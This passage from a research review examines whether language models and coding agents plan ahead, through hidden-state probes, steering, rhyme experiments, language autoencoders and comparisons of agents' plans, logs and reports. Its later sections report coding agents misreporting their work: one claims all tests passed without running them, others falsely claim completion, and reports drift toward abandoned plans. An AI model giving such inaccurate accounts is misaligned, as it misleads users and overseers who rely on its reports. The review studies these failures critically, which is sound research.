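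Weak agents may simply fail in more obvious ways. Mehtiyev and Assunção describe two agents that took almost the same number of actions on a one-line bug in Django. The agent using Claude 4 Sonnet reproduced the bug, made a single edit, checked it and succeeded. The agent using GPT-4, an older model, edited the code repeatedly, produced 28 syntax errors and never ran the project's tests. Anyone reading the second run could see that it was going badly. A strong agent is more likely to fail with a tidy fix that misses one case, which looks much like a correct fix until the hidden tests run.

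Weak agents might also explain part of an apparently conflicting result. *Doomed from the Start* (Ruan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trained hidden-state probes on three models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters, which played a text-based crafting game or shopped in a simulated online store. In some of these settings, the probes predicted failure well from the first round, when a predictor based on visible behaviour was barely better than chance.

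However, these AUCs pool different tasks. The behavioural predictor received only a few numbers, such as the length of the text, the model's confidence in its tokens and a count of error messages. The hidden states also reflected the task description, so the probes had a much better chance of recognising a difficult recipe or an awkward shopping request. Ruan and colleagues recorded four or eight runs per task, which would be enough to calculate a within-task AUC and see how much of the probes' advantage remains.

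A weak signal has limited practical value. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues replayed Laguna's recorded runs under a fixed token budget, with simulated monitors of different accuracy that could stop a run at step 5. The baseline was a policy that already directed the budget towards tasks with a good chance of success. Stopping runs improved on this baseline only when the monitor's within-task AUC reached about 0.84 with a budget of 10 million tokens, or about 0.93 with 5 million. The real monitors they tested scored 0.50 to 0.55 in the early steps. The threshold depends on the benchmark, and for the Qwen3-Coder runs even a perfect monitor made no difference until the budget reached 25 million tokens.

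### What this means for the horizon

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues drew on the same runs as Silva and colleagues but tested a different prediction. Silva and colleagues used hidden states from any point in the first part of a long run to predict the state of the program $k$ steps later. The new probes predicted the final result, using only the first ten steps. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues also excluded long Laguna runs, while the lookahead curves include only runs of at least 50 steps, so the two Laguna samples may have little overlap. Their study covered only Verified, although Laguna's lookahead scores were higher on Pro.

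The distance differs too. Laguna's median run on Verified has 55 steps, so at step 10 its end is 45 steps away, beyond the reported horizon of 25. At 50 steps, the original pooled AUC on Verified was only 0.52. Even if the 0.02 above chance came entirely from information about the individual run, a test with a standard error of 0.0193 would detect it less than one time in five. The near-chance scores are therefore compatible with the lookahead curves.

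The re-analysis undermines the claim that those curves are evidence of foresight. A predictor that recognised only task difficulty would pass both original controls, because it would work on unseen tasks, as Ge and colleagues show, and perform at chance when the labels were shuffled.

It also makes a strong reading of the horizon unlikely, in which the hidden states clearly indicate within the first few steps how a particular attempt will end. It leaves open whether they represent the current code and whether they anticipate an edit shortly before the agent makes it. The first edit in a run often comes after the steps these probes covered. In the earlier SymPy example, the first edit comes at step 10 and the successful one at step 19.

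Researchers could test whether the hidden states reflect a failing run or only a hard task by calculating a within-task AUC for each lookahead. They would compare two runs of the same task, one where the code passes its tests $k$ steps later and one where it fails. The hidden states would come from the same step and have the same present label, which would also remove the effects of elapsed time and label persistence. The public dataset has up to ten runs per task, so this needs no new runs, though there could be few usable pairs at long lookaheads.

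Such a test would be strict and could miss real foresight, because within-task AUC detects only what differs between runs. Suppose that in all ten runs, an agent works out the right fix for the SymPy bug as soon as it opens the file. Its hidden states would contain a plan many steps before the edit. But all ten runs would succeed, so the task would supply no pairs of successful and failed runs for testing predictions of the final result.

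### Predicting correctness before any code exists

The same difficulty affects studies that read the hidden state before the model has written anything. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, Di Cicco (2026) gave 444 programming puzzles from LiveCodeBench to Qwen3-4B, a small open model. A linear probe on the hidden state at the last token of the prompt predicted whether the model's first attempt would pass its tests. About 40% of the attempts passed. The probe's AUC on new puzzles was 0.881, averaged over 50 random splits.

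Long prompts tend to describe harder puzzles, so Di Cicco adjusted for length. For each of the 2,560 numbers in the hidden state, a regression estimated how it varies with the number of prompt tokens $n$, and the probe then received only the remainder:

$$h'_j = h_j - (a_j + b_j n)$$

After this adjustment, the AUC was still 0.842. A predictor that used only prompt length scored 0.657, and more flexible models of length did no better. The hidden state therefore contains information beyond prompt length.

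But length is a poor measure of difficulty. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, using two Qwen coding models on LiveCodeBench. They predicted whether at least one of five attempts at a problem would succeed, and added a baseline that made this prediction from the words of the problem.

| Predictor | 3-billion-parameter model | 7-billion-parameter model |
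|---|---|---|
| Prompt length | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Words in the prompt | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Hidden state before generation | 0.91 | 0.90 |

A baseline using only word frequencies scored within 0.06 of the hidden-state probe. Di Cicco's study used a different model and counted only the first attempt, so the numbers may not carry over exactly, but such a baseline would probably score far above 0.657 there too.

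The hidden state's remaining advantage could come from a better estimate of difficulty. On problems from a mathematics competition for school students, Lugoloobi and colleagues could predict from the hidden state both how hard the students found a problem and how often the model itself would solve it. These two kinds of difficulty were distinct, so the models apparently represent something about their own chances of success. They could do this without a plan, just as a student can often tell that a geometry problem is too hard for them without having any idea of the proof.

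Di Cicco's design cannot separate difficulty from foresight. It has one first attempt per puzzle, so there are no pairs from the same puzzle and $w$ is 0. Bulut points out that when $w$ is 0, no pooled AUC can by itself show that a probe has information about the individual attempt.

Collecting more attempts would not help either, because the hidden state at the last prompt token depends only on the prompt. It is the same for every attempt at a task, so the within-task AUC would be exactly 0.5. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues observed this with EarlyEval, a published tool that predicts whether coding agents will succeed. Before the agent's first action, EarlyEval's pooled AUC was as high as 0.72, but its within-task AUC was 0.500.

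At that point, nobody could predict more about passing or failing than the model's success rate on the puzzle. A high rate might mean that the model has already worked out an algorithm while reading the prompt, or only that it usually gets that kind of puzzle right. A probe could help distinguish these explanations by predicting something else, such as which algorithm the program will use on a puzzle with two equally good ones. A baseline trained on the prompt's text would show how well the wording alone predicts that choice.

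## When a prediction counts as a plan

Even a probe that passed all these tests would show only that a hidden state contains information about a later edit. An agent has a plan if that information also guides its actions before the edit.

### From prediction to plan

The argument from a successful probe to a plan has three premises, and each needs its own kind of experiment.

| Premise | How it can fail | What tests it |
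|---|---|---|
| The future outcome is decodable from the present hidden state | The probe fits noise | Probes on new tasks, with shuffled labels as a control |
| The information concerns that future step | The code is already on disk, the task is easy, or the text gives the answer away | Baselines that repeat the present or read only the text, and comparisons within a task |
| The model uses the information to choose the steps in between | The information is there, but nothing the model writes depends on it | Changing the hidden state and checking what the model writes next |

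Suppose a probe at step 15 of the SymPy run correctly predicts that the code will pass its tests at step 19. The agent may already have decided to move the offending line. If so, that decision should affect which parts of the function it reads at steps 16 to 18, and erasing the decision from the hidden state should change what it reads. If erasing it changes nothing, the agent may be deciding each step as it reaches it.

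*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) defines planning by what a model's representation of a later word causes. In forward planning, the representation causes the model to write that word. In backward planning, it also causes the model to write a lead-up that suits the word. A model counts as planning only if it does both. The paper uses a causal definition because future tokens can be predictable without planning. For example, a model that always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on has very predictable future tokens, but it only needs to add two to the last number.

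A model that has read "The capital of Texas" might already represent "Austin", and erasing that representation might stop it from writing "Austin" two words later. This would be forward planning. But the model can choose the word in between, "is", without knowing the capital, so there is no backward planning.

Backward planning requires the goal to shape the words that lead to it. Pre-caching only requires the model to do work that is no use for the next token, so a model can pre-cache without planning in this sense if what it stores for later doesn't affect the words before then.

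### Changing a hidden state

Researchers have two common ways to intervene. In activation patching, they run the model on two prompts, save a hidden state from one run and put it in the corresponding place in the other. In steering, they add a direction $v$ to the hidden state:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength, and a negative $\alpha$ pushes the state away from what $v$ represents. A common choice for $v$ is the average hidden state for one kind of prompt minus the average for another.

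If the output changes in the predicted way, information at that place is sufficient to influence it. The model may not need the information there, though, because the same information may be available elsewhere in the text. To test whether it does, researchers have to remove the information or block later tokens' access to it.

Intervention experiments had already given evidence that game-playing networks look ahead. Jenner and colleagues both read and changed the internal states of the chess program Leela, and Bush and colleagues did the same with a network that solves Sokoban puzzles. Games suit these experiments because a future move is definite enough for researchers to look for, erase or replace.

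### Planning and improvising in Python

In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani and colleagues turned the idea into a procedure for labelling a model's output as planned or improvised. They applied it to Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, on short Python exercises from the MBPP benchmark.

The procedure uses a sparse autoencoder and the logit lens. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites a model's internal activity as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. The logit lens passes a direction through the model's output layer to show which tokens that direction makes more likely.

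A feature has to meet two criteria to count as planning for a later token:

- **Future-token encoding:** the later token is among those that the feature promotes most, according to the logit lens.
- **Precursor influence:** suppressing the feature at an earlier position changes the next token, changes at least one token between that one and the target, and removes the target from the output.

If a feature promotes the target but suppressing it matters only just before the target appears, the model is improvising.

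Checking every feature would be very slow, because 26 layers, about 16,000 features per layer and a text of 100 tokens give about 42 million combinations. Nainani and colleagues therefore first find a small set of features, usually 20,000 to 30,000, that can recover at least 60% of the model's original prediction for the next token. They keep the features that promote some later token, called the target, and group those that share a layer, a position and a target, which gives about 50 features per group. Then they suppress each group at several strengths and let the model continue. For groups that pass this test, they work backwards through the text to find the earliest position where suppression still removes the target. Finally, they test the remaining features just before the target to identify improvisation.

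One exercise asks for a function that sorts a list of school subjects and marks by the second value in each pair. Gemma's answer contains this line:

`return sorted(marks, key=lambda x: x[1])`

Python counts from 0, so `x[1]` is the second value. After `marks`, the model could have closed the bracket, but it wrote a comma, which allows a sorting rule to follow. By then, features that promote the token "1" were already active, the earliest at the word `sorted`. The digit 1 does not appear in the prompt.

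When Nainani and colleagues suppressed these features, the model closed the bracket and stopped. The resulting line, `return sorted(marks)`, sorts by subject name and fails the tests. The example meets all the conditions because suppressing the features replaced the comma with a bracket and removed the rest of the line, including the 1. Nainani and colleagues conclude that the model wrote the comma because it was planning to write the 1.

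Of 60 exercises that the instruction-tuned version of Gemma had solved, the procedure labelled 13 as planned and 11 as improvised, and left the other 36 unlabelled. The model switched between planning and improvising even on similar exercises, and sometimes from one token to the next.

The base version, which had no instruction tuning, solved all 11 improvised exercises but only 7 of the 13 planned ones. If its six failures had been spread at random among the 24 exercises, the chance of all six falling in the planned group would have been about 1.3%. But the planned exercises may just be harder. The instruction-tuned model's perfect score on both groups can't rule this out, because the researchers chose only exercises it had solved.

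The base model also seemed to plan, though sometimes badly. In an exercise on tetrahedral numbers, it had features for the "2" in the correct formula and for a minus sign from a wrong one, and it followed the wrong one. Suppressing the minus-sign features made it write the correct formula. Nainani and colleagues infer that instruction tuning improves the choice between plans rather than creating the ability to plan. This intervention is more convincing than most because damaging a model rarely improves its answers.

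### What suppression can and can't show

Strong suppression can break the output altogether. In another part of the tetrahedral exercise, it made the model repeat the word "the" endlessly. This removed the target, as the criteria require, along with everything else. Nainani and colleagues don't count such cases as planning, but milder damage of this kind could leave the code readable and go unnoticed.

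They also exclude targets that already occur in the prompt, since a feature that promotes the word "for" may only reflect an earlier "for". This removes exact repeats but not paraphrases. For example, the instructions for the sorting exercise include the phrase "second value", which in Python means index 1, so the features for "1" could reflect the instructions.

Some features have several unrelated meanings. Nainani and colleagues found some that met both criteria even though only one of each feature's ten most promoted tokens was related to the exercise. Suppressing such a feature removes all its meanings at once, so the output may change for reasons unrelated to the target.

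A more serious problem appears in the tetrahedral exercise, where the procedure traces the plan for the "2" in the formula back to the word "find" in the instruction "Write a function to find the nth tetrahedral number". At that word, the model has not yet read "tetrahedral", so the hidden state there can't contain a plan for this formula. The feature may still affect the answer, but at least the reported starting point of this plan must be wrong.

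A feature that only promotes commas can also satisfy precursor influence. If suppressing it replaces the comma after `sorted(marks` with a closing bracket, the call is complete and doesn't need `x[1]`, so all three conditions are met. The same is true of anything else that replaces the comma with a bracket. Nainani and colleagues also require a feature to promote "1", but meeting that requirement doesn't show that promoting "1" produced the comma.

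Replacing the target would be a better test than removing it. If the features for "1" encode the plan, replacing them with the features for "0" should leave the comma in place and produce `key=lambda x: x[0]`, which sorts by the first value. General damage to the model would be unlikely to have such a specific effect.

### Rhymes at the line break

The best-known evidence that language models plan comes from poetry. *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". When they inserted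 an unrelated word such as "green", the model ended the line with that word.

The words before the rhyme changed along with the rhyme, so this looks like both forward and backward planning. But the evidence consists of a few examples from a model whose internals outsiders can't examine. When Nainani and colleagues gave the same first line to Gemma-2-2B, it completed the rhyme with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", and no feature met both of their criteria. Features for "habit" mattered only at the last word, so a model can evidently write a good rhyme without a detectable plan.

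In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui compared probes with interventions on the same task. They had models from three open families (Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3) complete 1,200 couplets, and trained linear probes to predict the last word of the second line.

In the largest model of each family, the rhyme was much easier to predict from the hidden state at the line break than from the hidden states at the first words of the second line, even though those words are closer to the rhyme. In Gemma-3, the difference in accuracy between the break and the first new token grew from 0.11 in the smallest model to 0.38 in the largest. In Qwen3 and Llama-3 models of up to 8 billion parameters, the difference was indistinguishable from zero.

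The rhyme comes about eight tokens after the line break on average. Ma and Rui's control probes failed at that distance on ordinary text, so the signal in couplets isn't a general property of hidden states. However, the first line already determines the sound the second must end with. A hidden state that merely copied the sound of "fright" would help a probe predict "night", even if the model had not yet chosen a word.

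Ma and Rui then used activation patching to test whether the models used the information at the line break. They wrote pairs of first lines with different endings, such as "a sudden sense of fright" and "a sudden sense of fear". They took hidden states from a run on the "fear" line, put them into a run on the "fright" line, and counted how often the couplet ended in a rhyme for "fear". The table shows the results of replacing the hidden states of every layer at one token.

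| Model | Patch at the last word | Patch at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, a probe can read the rhyme from the hidden state at the line break, but replacing that state has almost no effect. These models evidently get the rhyme by attending back to the last word of the first line. The line break therefore meets the first premise but not the third.

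Gemma-3-27B was the only one of the 14 models in which the line break had a clear effect. When Ma and Rui patched one layer at a time, the last word's effect dropped sharply around layer 30, while the line break's effect rose, peaking at 63% at layer 33. As a control, they patched in hidden states from an unrelated sentence at the last word. These almost never produced the target rhyme, so the last word's effect wasn't due to general disruption.

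Ma and Rui traced the transfer to five attention heads, which copy information from earlier tokens to the current one. No single head had a measurable effect. They ranked the heads by how strongly they attended from the line break to the last word, then patched the top ones together. Patching the top three did almost nothing, but patching the top five produced the new rhyme 46% of the time. A stricter version that changed only what these heads had copied from the last word reached 57%, about 90% of the effect of replacing the whole hidden state at the best layer. Patching randomly chosen heads had no effect.

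All the patching results come from only five pairs of prompts, so the percentages are uncertain. The 95% interval for the 63% peak runs from 48% to 78%. But the difference between Gemma-3-27B and the other models is far too large for this uncertainty to explain.

The line break may also be only one of two places from which the model can get the rhyme. Gemma-3-27B still rhymed well when Maar and colleagues stopped later tokens from attending to either the line break or the last word alone, but it failed when they blocked both. The information at the line break is therefore enough to change the rhyme, but the model can rhyme without it.

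### The words before the rhyme

Ma and Rui scored only the rhyme at the end of the line, so their results concern forward planning. Maar and colleagues also examined the words leading up to the rhyme, in 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They built steering vectors for pairs of rhymes, such as "-ing" and "-ight", and added each vector at a single token.

Steering at the last word of the first line changed the rhyme in every model. Steering at the line break had a strong effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B, and the Gemma3 27B result agrees with Ma and Rui's. The effect at the last word is not very surprising, because steering there resembles changing that word in the prompt, which should change the rhyme whether or not the model plans ahead.

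Maar and colleagues looked for backward planning by removing the first line and the rhyming word, then letting the model finish what was left. For example, after a line ending in "brick", Gemma2 9B wrote "And stood for years, enduring every trick". They would then give the model only "And stood for years, enduring every" and count how often it chose a word that rhymed with "brick". If the line leads up to that sound, the model should choose a rhyming word more often than chance.

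It did so in every model. Lines that the models wrote under steering led to the new rhyme about as often as ordinary lines led to the original one. Maar and colleagues conclude that all of these models plan implicitly, even at 1 billion parameters.

Hanna and Ameisen reached a more cautious conclusion about Qwen-3 models with up to 14 billion parameters, finding forward planning but little evidence of backward planning. Steering the larger models towards a new rhyme worked up to 40% of the time and changed some of the words before it, but those words didn't seem to make the new rhyme more likely. When Hanna and Ameisen kept steering the model and gave it a second line without its last word, it produced the new rhyme equally often whether that line came from a steered or an ordinary run.

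The difference may come from the tests. Hanna and Ameisen left the first line and the steering in place, strong cues that could hide a small contribution from the words in between. Maar and colleagues removed both, so even a small contribution would show. If so, the models prepare for the rhyme a little, but the preparation hardly affects whether they reach it.

Both teams found clearer backward planning in the choice between "a" and "an". A model that completes "Someone who handles financial records is" has to write "an" if the next word will be "accountant". Qwen-3 14B usually got this right, while the two smallest models always chose "a". When Hanna and Ameisen suppressed features for "accountant", the model became less likely to write "an". When they multiplied those features by five in cases that a model had got wrong, "an" became much more likely. Maar and colleagues changed the article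 in all 23 models by steering them.

In this example, the goal is two tokens away and affects one token before it. Twenty-five steps of a typical coding run cover about 17,500 tokens, so all of these experiments involve much shorter distances than the Silva study.

The goals in these experiments are also often imprecise. Maar and colleagues tried to steer a couplet towards "light" rather than "night", which rhymes with it. This changed the probability of the chosen word by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma2 9B and 50 in Gemma3 27B, a smaller effect than they achieved when steering towards a whole rhyme family. The smaller model in particular seems to represent the rhyme sound more strongly than any one word.

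### Putting a hidden state into words

Interventions usually require researchers to guess what the plan might contain. A natural language autoencoder instead describes a hidden state in ordinary text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) build one from two copies of a language model. One copy turns a hidden state into a short description, and the other tries to rebuild the state from the description alone. Training rewards both copies when the rebuilt state is close to the original.

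The team at Anthropic returned to the carrot couplet with a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. The description of the hidden state at the line break mentioned a rabbit. They replaced "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese", then converted the original and edited descriptions back into hidden states. Steering the model along the difference between these two states made it end its line with "mouse" or "house" in many cases.

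The method worked only about half the time, and some of the lines were odd. Replacing the hidden state outright had no effect on Opus 4.6 but worked on Claude Haiku 3.5. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that, because the edited description contained the word "mouse", the steering may have promoted that word in general rather than a plan to end the line with it.

In another of their examples, they gave Opus 4.6 a code tool, as a coding agent would have, and asked it to solve an arithmetic problem. They had rigged the tool to return 492 instead of 491. The model reported 491 and did not mention the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before calling the tool. A separate method, which traces how features influence one another, supported this and showed that the early answer influenced the report more than the tool's output did. This is good evidence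 that a model can hold a result across a tool call and use it later, although the prompt contained all the text it needed to work out that result.

For a coding agent, a description could be much more informative than a probe's score. If the description at step 15 of the SymPy run mentioned moving the assignment of `kern`, researchers could compare it with the edit at step 19. They would still have to check whether the agent had already written that it intended to make this change. The network that produces the descriptions is a language model, so it might also generate a plausible fix from a hidden state that contains only information about the bug.

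The descriptions often contain false details too. *how robust are natural language autoencoders* reports that 64% of the claims about Opus 4.6 fit the text the model had read when they concerned its theme, but only 24% did when they concerned specific details. The paper also shows that a description can be false even when the hidden states are rebuilt accurately from it. An autoencoder for a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, was trained starting from deliberately false descriptions. It accounted for 68% of the variation in the hidden states, compared with 70% for one with a normal start, yet 99.3% of its claims were implausible.

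Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend trusting broad themes over details, giving more weight to claims that recur at neighbouring tokens, and confirming anything important by another method. This advice is hard to apply to coding agents, because the details of a fix matter most. Their method also takes a lot of compute, since it generates about 500 tokens of description for each hidden state. They consider it impractical to describe every token in texts longer than about 10,000 tokens, and the median run in the Silva dataset has 36,000.

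### The missing test on coding agents

Silva and colleagues ran no causal test. Their 25-step result concerns the first premise, and the objections about label persistence and task difficulty concern the second. They leave the third premise to future work, for which they propose steering the agent along a probe's direction and measuring the effect on the edit that follows.

In its simplest form, the experiment would take the weights $w$ of the probe that predicts passing code $k$ steps later and add them to the hidden state as the agent works:

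$$h' = h + \alpha\,\frac{w}{\lVert w \rVert}$$

Dividing by the length of $w$ lets the researchers use the same steering strength for different directions. They would let the agent continue from the same point many times, with and without steering, and compare how often the code passes $k$ steps later. They would also steer with random directions of the same length to measure how much of the effect comes from disturbing the model. Finally, they would steer with the direction of the probe for the current code to test whether training on future labels adds anything.

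This experiment would need nearly 400 runs in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 50 to 60%. Silva and colleagues' existing runs could supply the directions, but every steered run would have to be new.

A change in the success rate would also be hard to interpret. If the probe mostly detects easy tasks, steering along its direction might make the agent act as though its task were easy, for instance by running fewer tests and submitting sooner. This could change the success rate without affecting any plan. Finding no effect would also be inconclusive, because the agent can reread the whole text at every token and recover whatever the steering had changed. A clear improvement would be valuable in practice, but even that wouldn't show what the agent had intended to write.

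A more specific target would help, as it did with rhymes. The SymPy bug can be fixed in at least two ways, by giving `kern` an initial value or by moving the line that uses it. Researchers could group runs by which fix the agent later makes, average the hidden states in each group at the same early point, and subtract one average from the other. They could then steer new runs along the resulting direction and see which fix the agent makes.

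Researchers should also examine what the agent does before the edit. An agent that intends to move the line should read the code around its new position and perhaps test different inputs. If steering changed the fix but not these earlier steps, the hidden state would influence the edit without guiding the work that leads to it. If both changed in the expected way, the result would support all three premises.

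The hidden states would have to come from before the agent mentions either fix. Otherwise, the direction might only reflect a sentence the agent has already written, such as "I'll move this line below the loop". Agents often announce their next change, so in many runs only a few steps may separate finding the bug from stating the fix.

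## Written plans and the work that follows

Many agents write down what they intend to do in their reasoning, a message to the user or a to-do list. Anyone can read these plans and compare them with the later steps, whereas finding a plan in a hidden state takes probes and causal tests. An agent can have one kind of plan without the other. It may write a list because its instructions require one and then ignore it, or it may work toward a particular fix without mentioning it.

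### How text extends an agent's reach

Suppose the agent in the SymPy example writes a list at step 5: reproduce the crash, fix `kernS`, try other inputs, add a test. At step 20 the function works, and the agent can read the last item in its earlier text and add the test, even if its hidden states at step 5 contained nothing about step 20 beyond the words of the list. An agent whose hidden states encode only the next step or two could work through fifty items this way.

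The list also makes probes harder to interpret. A probe that predicts ten steps early that the agent will add a test may be detecting only the fourth item on the list.

A list written early in a long run can end up tens of thousands of tokens behind the model's current step. Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, built a harness that stores the plan separately and adds the latest version to the model's input at every step. They ran four models with and without this feature on SWE-bench Verified and on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. The stored plan helped weaker models keep going long enough to attempt an edit, which raised their success rate and their cost. Stronger models succeeded about as often as before but cost less, mainly because they did less redundant checking after an edit. All the models could still plan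 in their reasoning without the feature, so the experiment measures the value of keeping a plan in the input rather than the value of planning.

### Plans, actions and reports in 5,851 sessions

*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, September 2026) compares what agents planned, did and reported in SWE-chat, a public collection of coding-agent sessions from developers working on their own code. A language model extracted the planned actions from the agents' text and the claims from their final messages. The 355,942 tool calls came from the harness's log. To compare the three records, the researchers reduced each to a sequence of action types, such as reading, writing and executing.

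They measured how far an agent departed from its plan $P$ by finding the longest sequence of planned actions that also occurs, in the same order, in the log $L$:

$$\mathrm{Div} = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{LCS}(P,L)}{|P|}$$

For example, an agent plans to read a function, edit it, run the tests and edit the documentation. It does the first three but never edits the documentation. Three of the four planned actions appear in order, so the divergence is 0.25.

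In the 2,646 sessions with both a plan and a log, the average divergence was 0.36, and agents abandoned an average of 27.7% of their planned steps. Both figures are rough. An edit to any file counts as carrying out a planned edit, which makes agents look more faithful to their plans than they are. But the researchers also checked 171 extracted plan steps by hand and found that 33 were not in the agent's text, and these invented steps make agents look less faithful.

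An agent's departure from its plan did not predict whether the developer later changed the agent's code (odds ratio 1.00, 95% interval 0.74 to 1.35). This is reasonable, since an agent that learns something from a failed test should change its plan.

The plans were also short, with a median of six actions compared with 59 executed, so even a written plan often covers only a small part of the run. Agents tended to write task lists early, worded around the user's request, and prose plans later, covering the next few steps. In sessions with both, the two overlapped only weakly.

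The final reports referred to 9.4% of the executed actions. This figure is low mostly because the reports were brief. A typical report made four claims, each of which could match only one action, so it could cover at most 7% of the 59 actions in a typical session. The language model that had extracted the plans and claims also tried to use the report alone to list the types of action in the log. Its average $F_1$, a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both missing and invented actions, was 0.20.

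Some claims had no support in the log. One agent searched the test files without running them, then reported that all tests passed. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich draw no conclusion about how common this is, because the language model that judged the claims was much more lenient than a human reader. In *AgentSWE* (2026), which tests whether coding agents can build other agents, nine final reports conflicted with the records, and all nine claimed completion. The records were consistent with all 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure.

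### Do reports drift back to the plan?

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also asked whether a report $R$ resembles the plan more than the work. Their index is positive when it does:

$$\mathrm{Rep} = \frac{\mathrm{LCS}(R,P)-\mathrm{LCS}(R,L)}{|R|}$$

The index of how much agents' reports favoured the plan had a median of zero, so reports did not generally favour it. But the index rose as the work diverged from the plan, with a rank correlation of 0.55. The researchers conclude that when agents abandon a plan, their reports make the work sound closer to the plan than it was.

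Part of this pattern follows from the arithmetic. If every planned action appears in the log in order, any sequence that fits the plan also fits the log, and the index can't be positive. Each planned action missing from the log raises the highest possible value by $1/|R|$:

$$\mathrm{Rep} \le \frac{|P|}{|R|}\,\mathrm{Div}$$

The index can therefore rise higher as divergence grows, whatever the agent writes. The researchers adjusted for the lengths of the three sequences, which hardly changed the result, but the adjustment doesn't remove the limit that divergence places on the index. A better control would swap reports between sessions and recalculate the index. If it still rose as steeply with divergence, the pattern would not be evidence of how agents describe their work.

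### Plans that come with the instructions

Many harnesses give the agent a plan, which makes compliance easier to measure because researchers don't have to extract the plan from the agent's prose. *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) examined 21,120 runs by four models in SWE-agent. The standard plan has four phases: navigate the code, reproduce the bug, patch it and validate the patch.

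Their compliance score is the geometric mean of three parts. One is the share of phases that occur, another is the share that first occur in the right order, and the third falls when the agent does things outside the plan. An agent that navigates, patches and submits covers two of the four phases, in the right order and with nothing extra, so it scores

$$(0.5 \times 0.5 \times 1)^{1/3} \approx 0.63$$

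Devstral-small usually went through the phases in order but added steps of its own, while GPT-5 mini often skipped reproducing the bug. Compliance was higher in successful runs, but that alone doesn't show that following the plan helps, because when a bug is easy, it may be easier both to fix it and to follow the plan.

Experiments that change the plan give stronger evidence. Success rates fell when the researchers removed the plan, and fell further when they substituted a poor one. Repeating the standard plan every five steps reduced violations and improved results, as we would expect if the plan's influence weakens as the text grows. Adding sensible-looking phases early in the plan could also lower performance, particularly when they didn't match the model's usual way of working. Agents evidently have habits from training that a written plan doesn't fully override.

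Compliance averaged 13% lower on SWE-bench Pro than on SWE-bench Verified. Liu and colleagues suggest that the harder tasks need more guidance than four general phases can provide.

### When a run goes wrong

If agents commit to an approach early, failed runs should contain early mistakes that the agents never undo. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) looked for such mistakes in 1,184 failed Terminal-Bench runs by seven models in three harnesses. A language model drafted the annotations, and two people checked each run and decided the final labels.

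They marked three points in each run. The decisive error, which eventually caused the failure, came at a median of about step 7. Lock-in, the point after which the agent never got back on course, came at a median of about step 12. The first visible sign of a problem in the agent's output came at a median of about step 16. The median run had 27 steps.

These points can be many steps apart. In one run, a command to enter a code repository failed at step 2 without an error message. The agent assumed the command had worked and built a website in the wrong directory. The annotators placed lock-in at step 6, but nothing looked wrong until step 23, when the version-control tool reported that the directory was not a repository.

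The time available for recovery was usually short. The median gap between the decisive error and lock-in was one step. The median steps at which the two events occurred are five apart, because a minority of runs had very long gaps. There was no gap in 39% of the runs, and in 20% it exceeded ten steps.

These results fit early commitment, but "lock-in" is judged in hindsight. Every run in the sample failed, so each must have a point after which the agent didn't recover, even if it could have. Continuing each run many times from that point would show how often recovery was still possible. Among the 610 successful runs, 71% contained at least one error that the agent corrected, so an early error alone doesn't determine the outcome.

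Early commitment also does not require a long internal plan. In the website example, the mistaken assumption stayed in the agent's text and the misplaced files stayed on disk, and both affected the next twenty steps. So the final outcome can depend on step 2 even if the agent never plans more than one step ahead.

False premises caused 30.7% of decisive errors, more than any other cause. An agent working from a false premise treats it as true, so its hidden states may contain no sign of an error. This could be one reason Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found almost no within-task signal in the first ten steps, though they studied different models and tasks.

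Agents make some commitments later. *What Resolve Rate Hides* (Shu, Chong and colleagues, 2026) compared failed and successful runs of the same tasks among 2,500 runs on Verified. The two groups differed little in which files the agents chose, but they did differ in which functions the agents chose within those files and in how they finished the job. Many failing agents evidently reach the right file and go wrong afterwards.

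### What the visible actions already reveal

An agent's next step is often easy to guess from its previous ones, because agents tend to run tests after an edit and submit after the tests pass. In *Automata from Agent Traces* (August 2026), Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues measured how well such patterns predict the next step. They turned 2,000 SWE-agent runs into sequences, using 24 different symbols for actions such as searching, editing and submitting. From these they built an automaton, a simple model that looks only at the latest symbol and predicts the one that most often followed it. They also trained an LSTM, a small neural network that can use up to 50 earlier symbols.

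The sequences include both the agent's actions and the environment's replies. A reply follows every action, so replies are trivial to predict. They probably account for nearly all of the 49.1% accuracy that a predictor gets by always guessing the most common symbol. If so, and if the other two predictors get every reply right, we can estimate their accuracy on the agent's own actions by removing that 49.1%.

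| Predictor | All symbols | Agent's actions only (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| Most common symbol | 49.1% | 0% |
| Automaton | 65.7% | 33% |
| LSTM | 85.0% | 71% |

The table's results for SWE-agent seem to contradict Cho and colleagues' conclusion that an agent's behaviour depends mostly on its previous action. Just before the agent acts, the latest symbol is a reply, so the automaton no longer retains the agent's previous action and can do little more than predict the most common one. The LSTM does much better because it has access to the earlier sequence.

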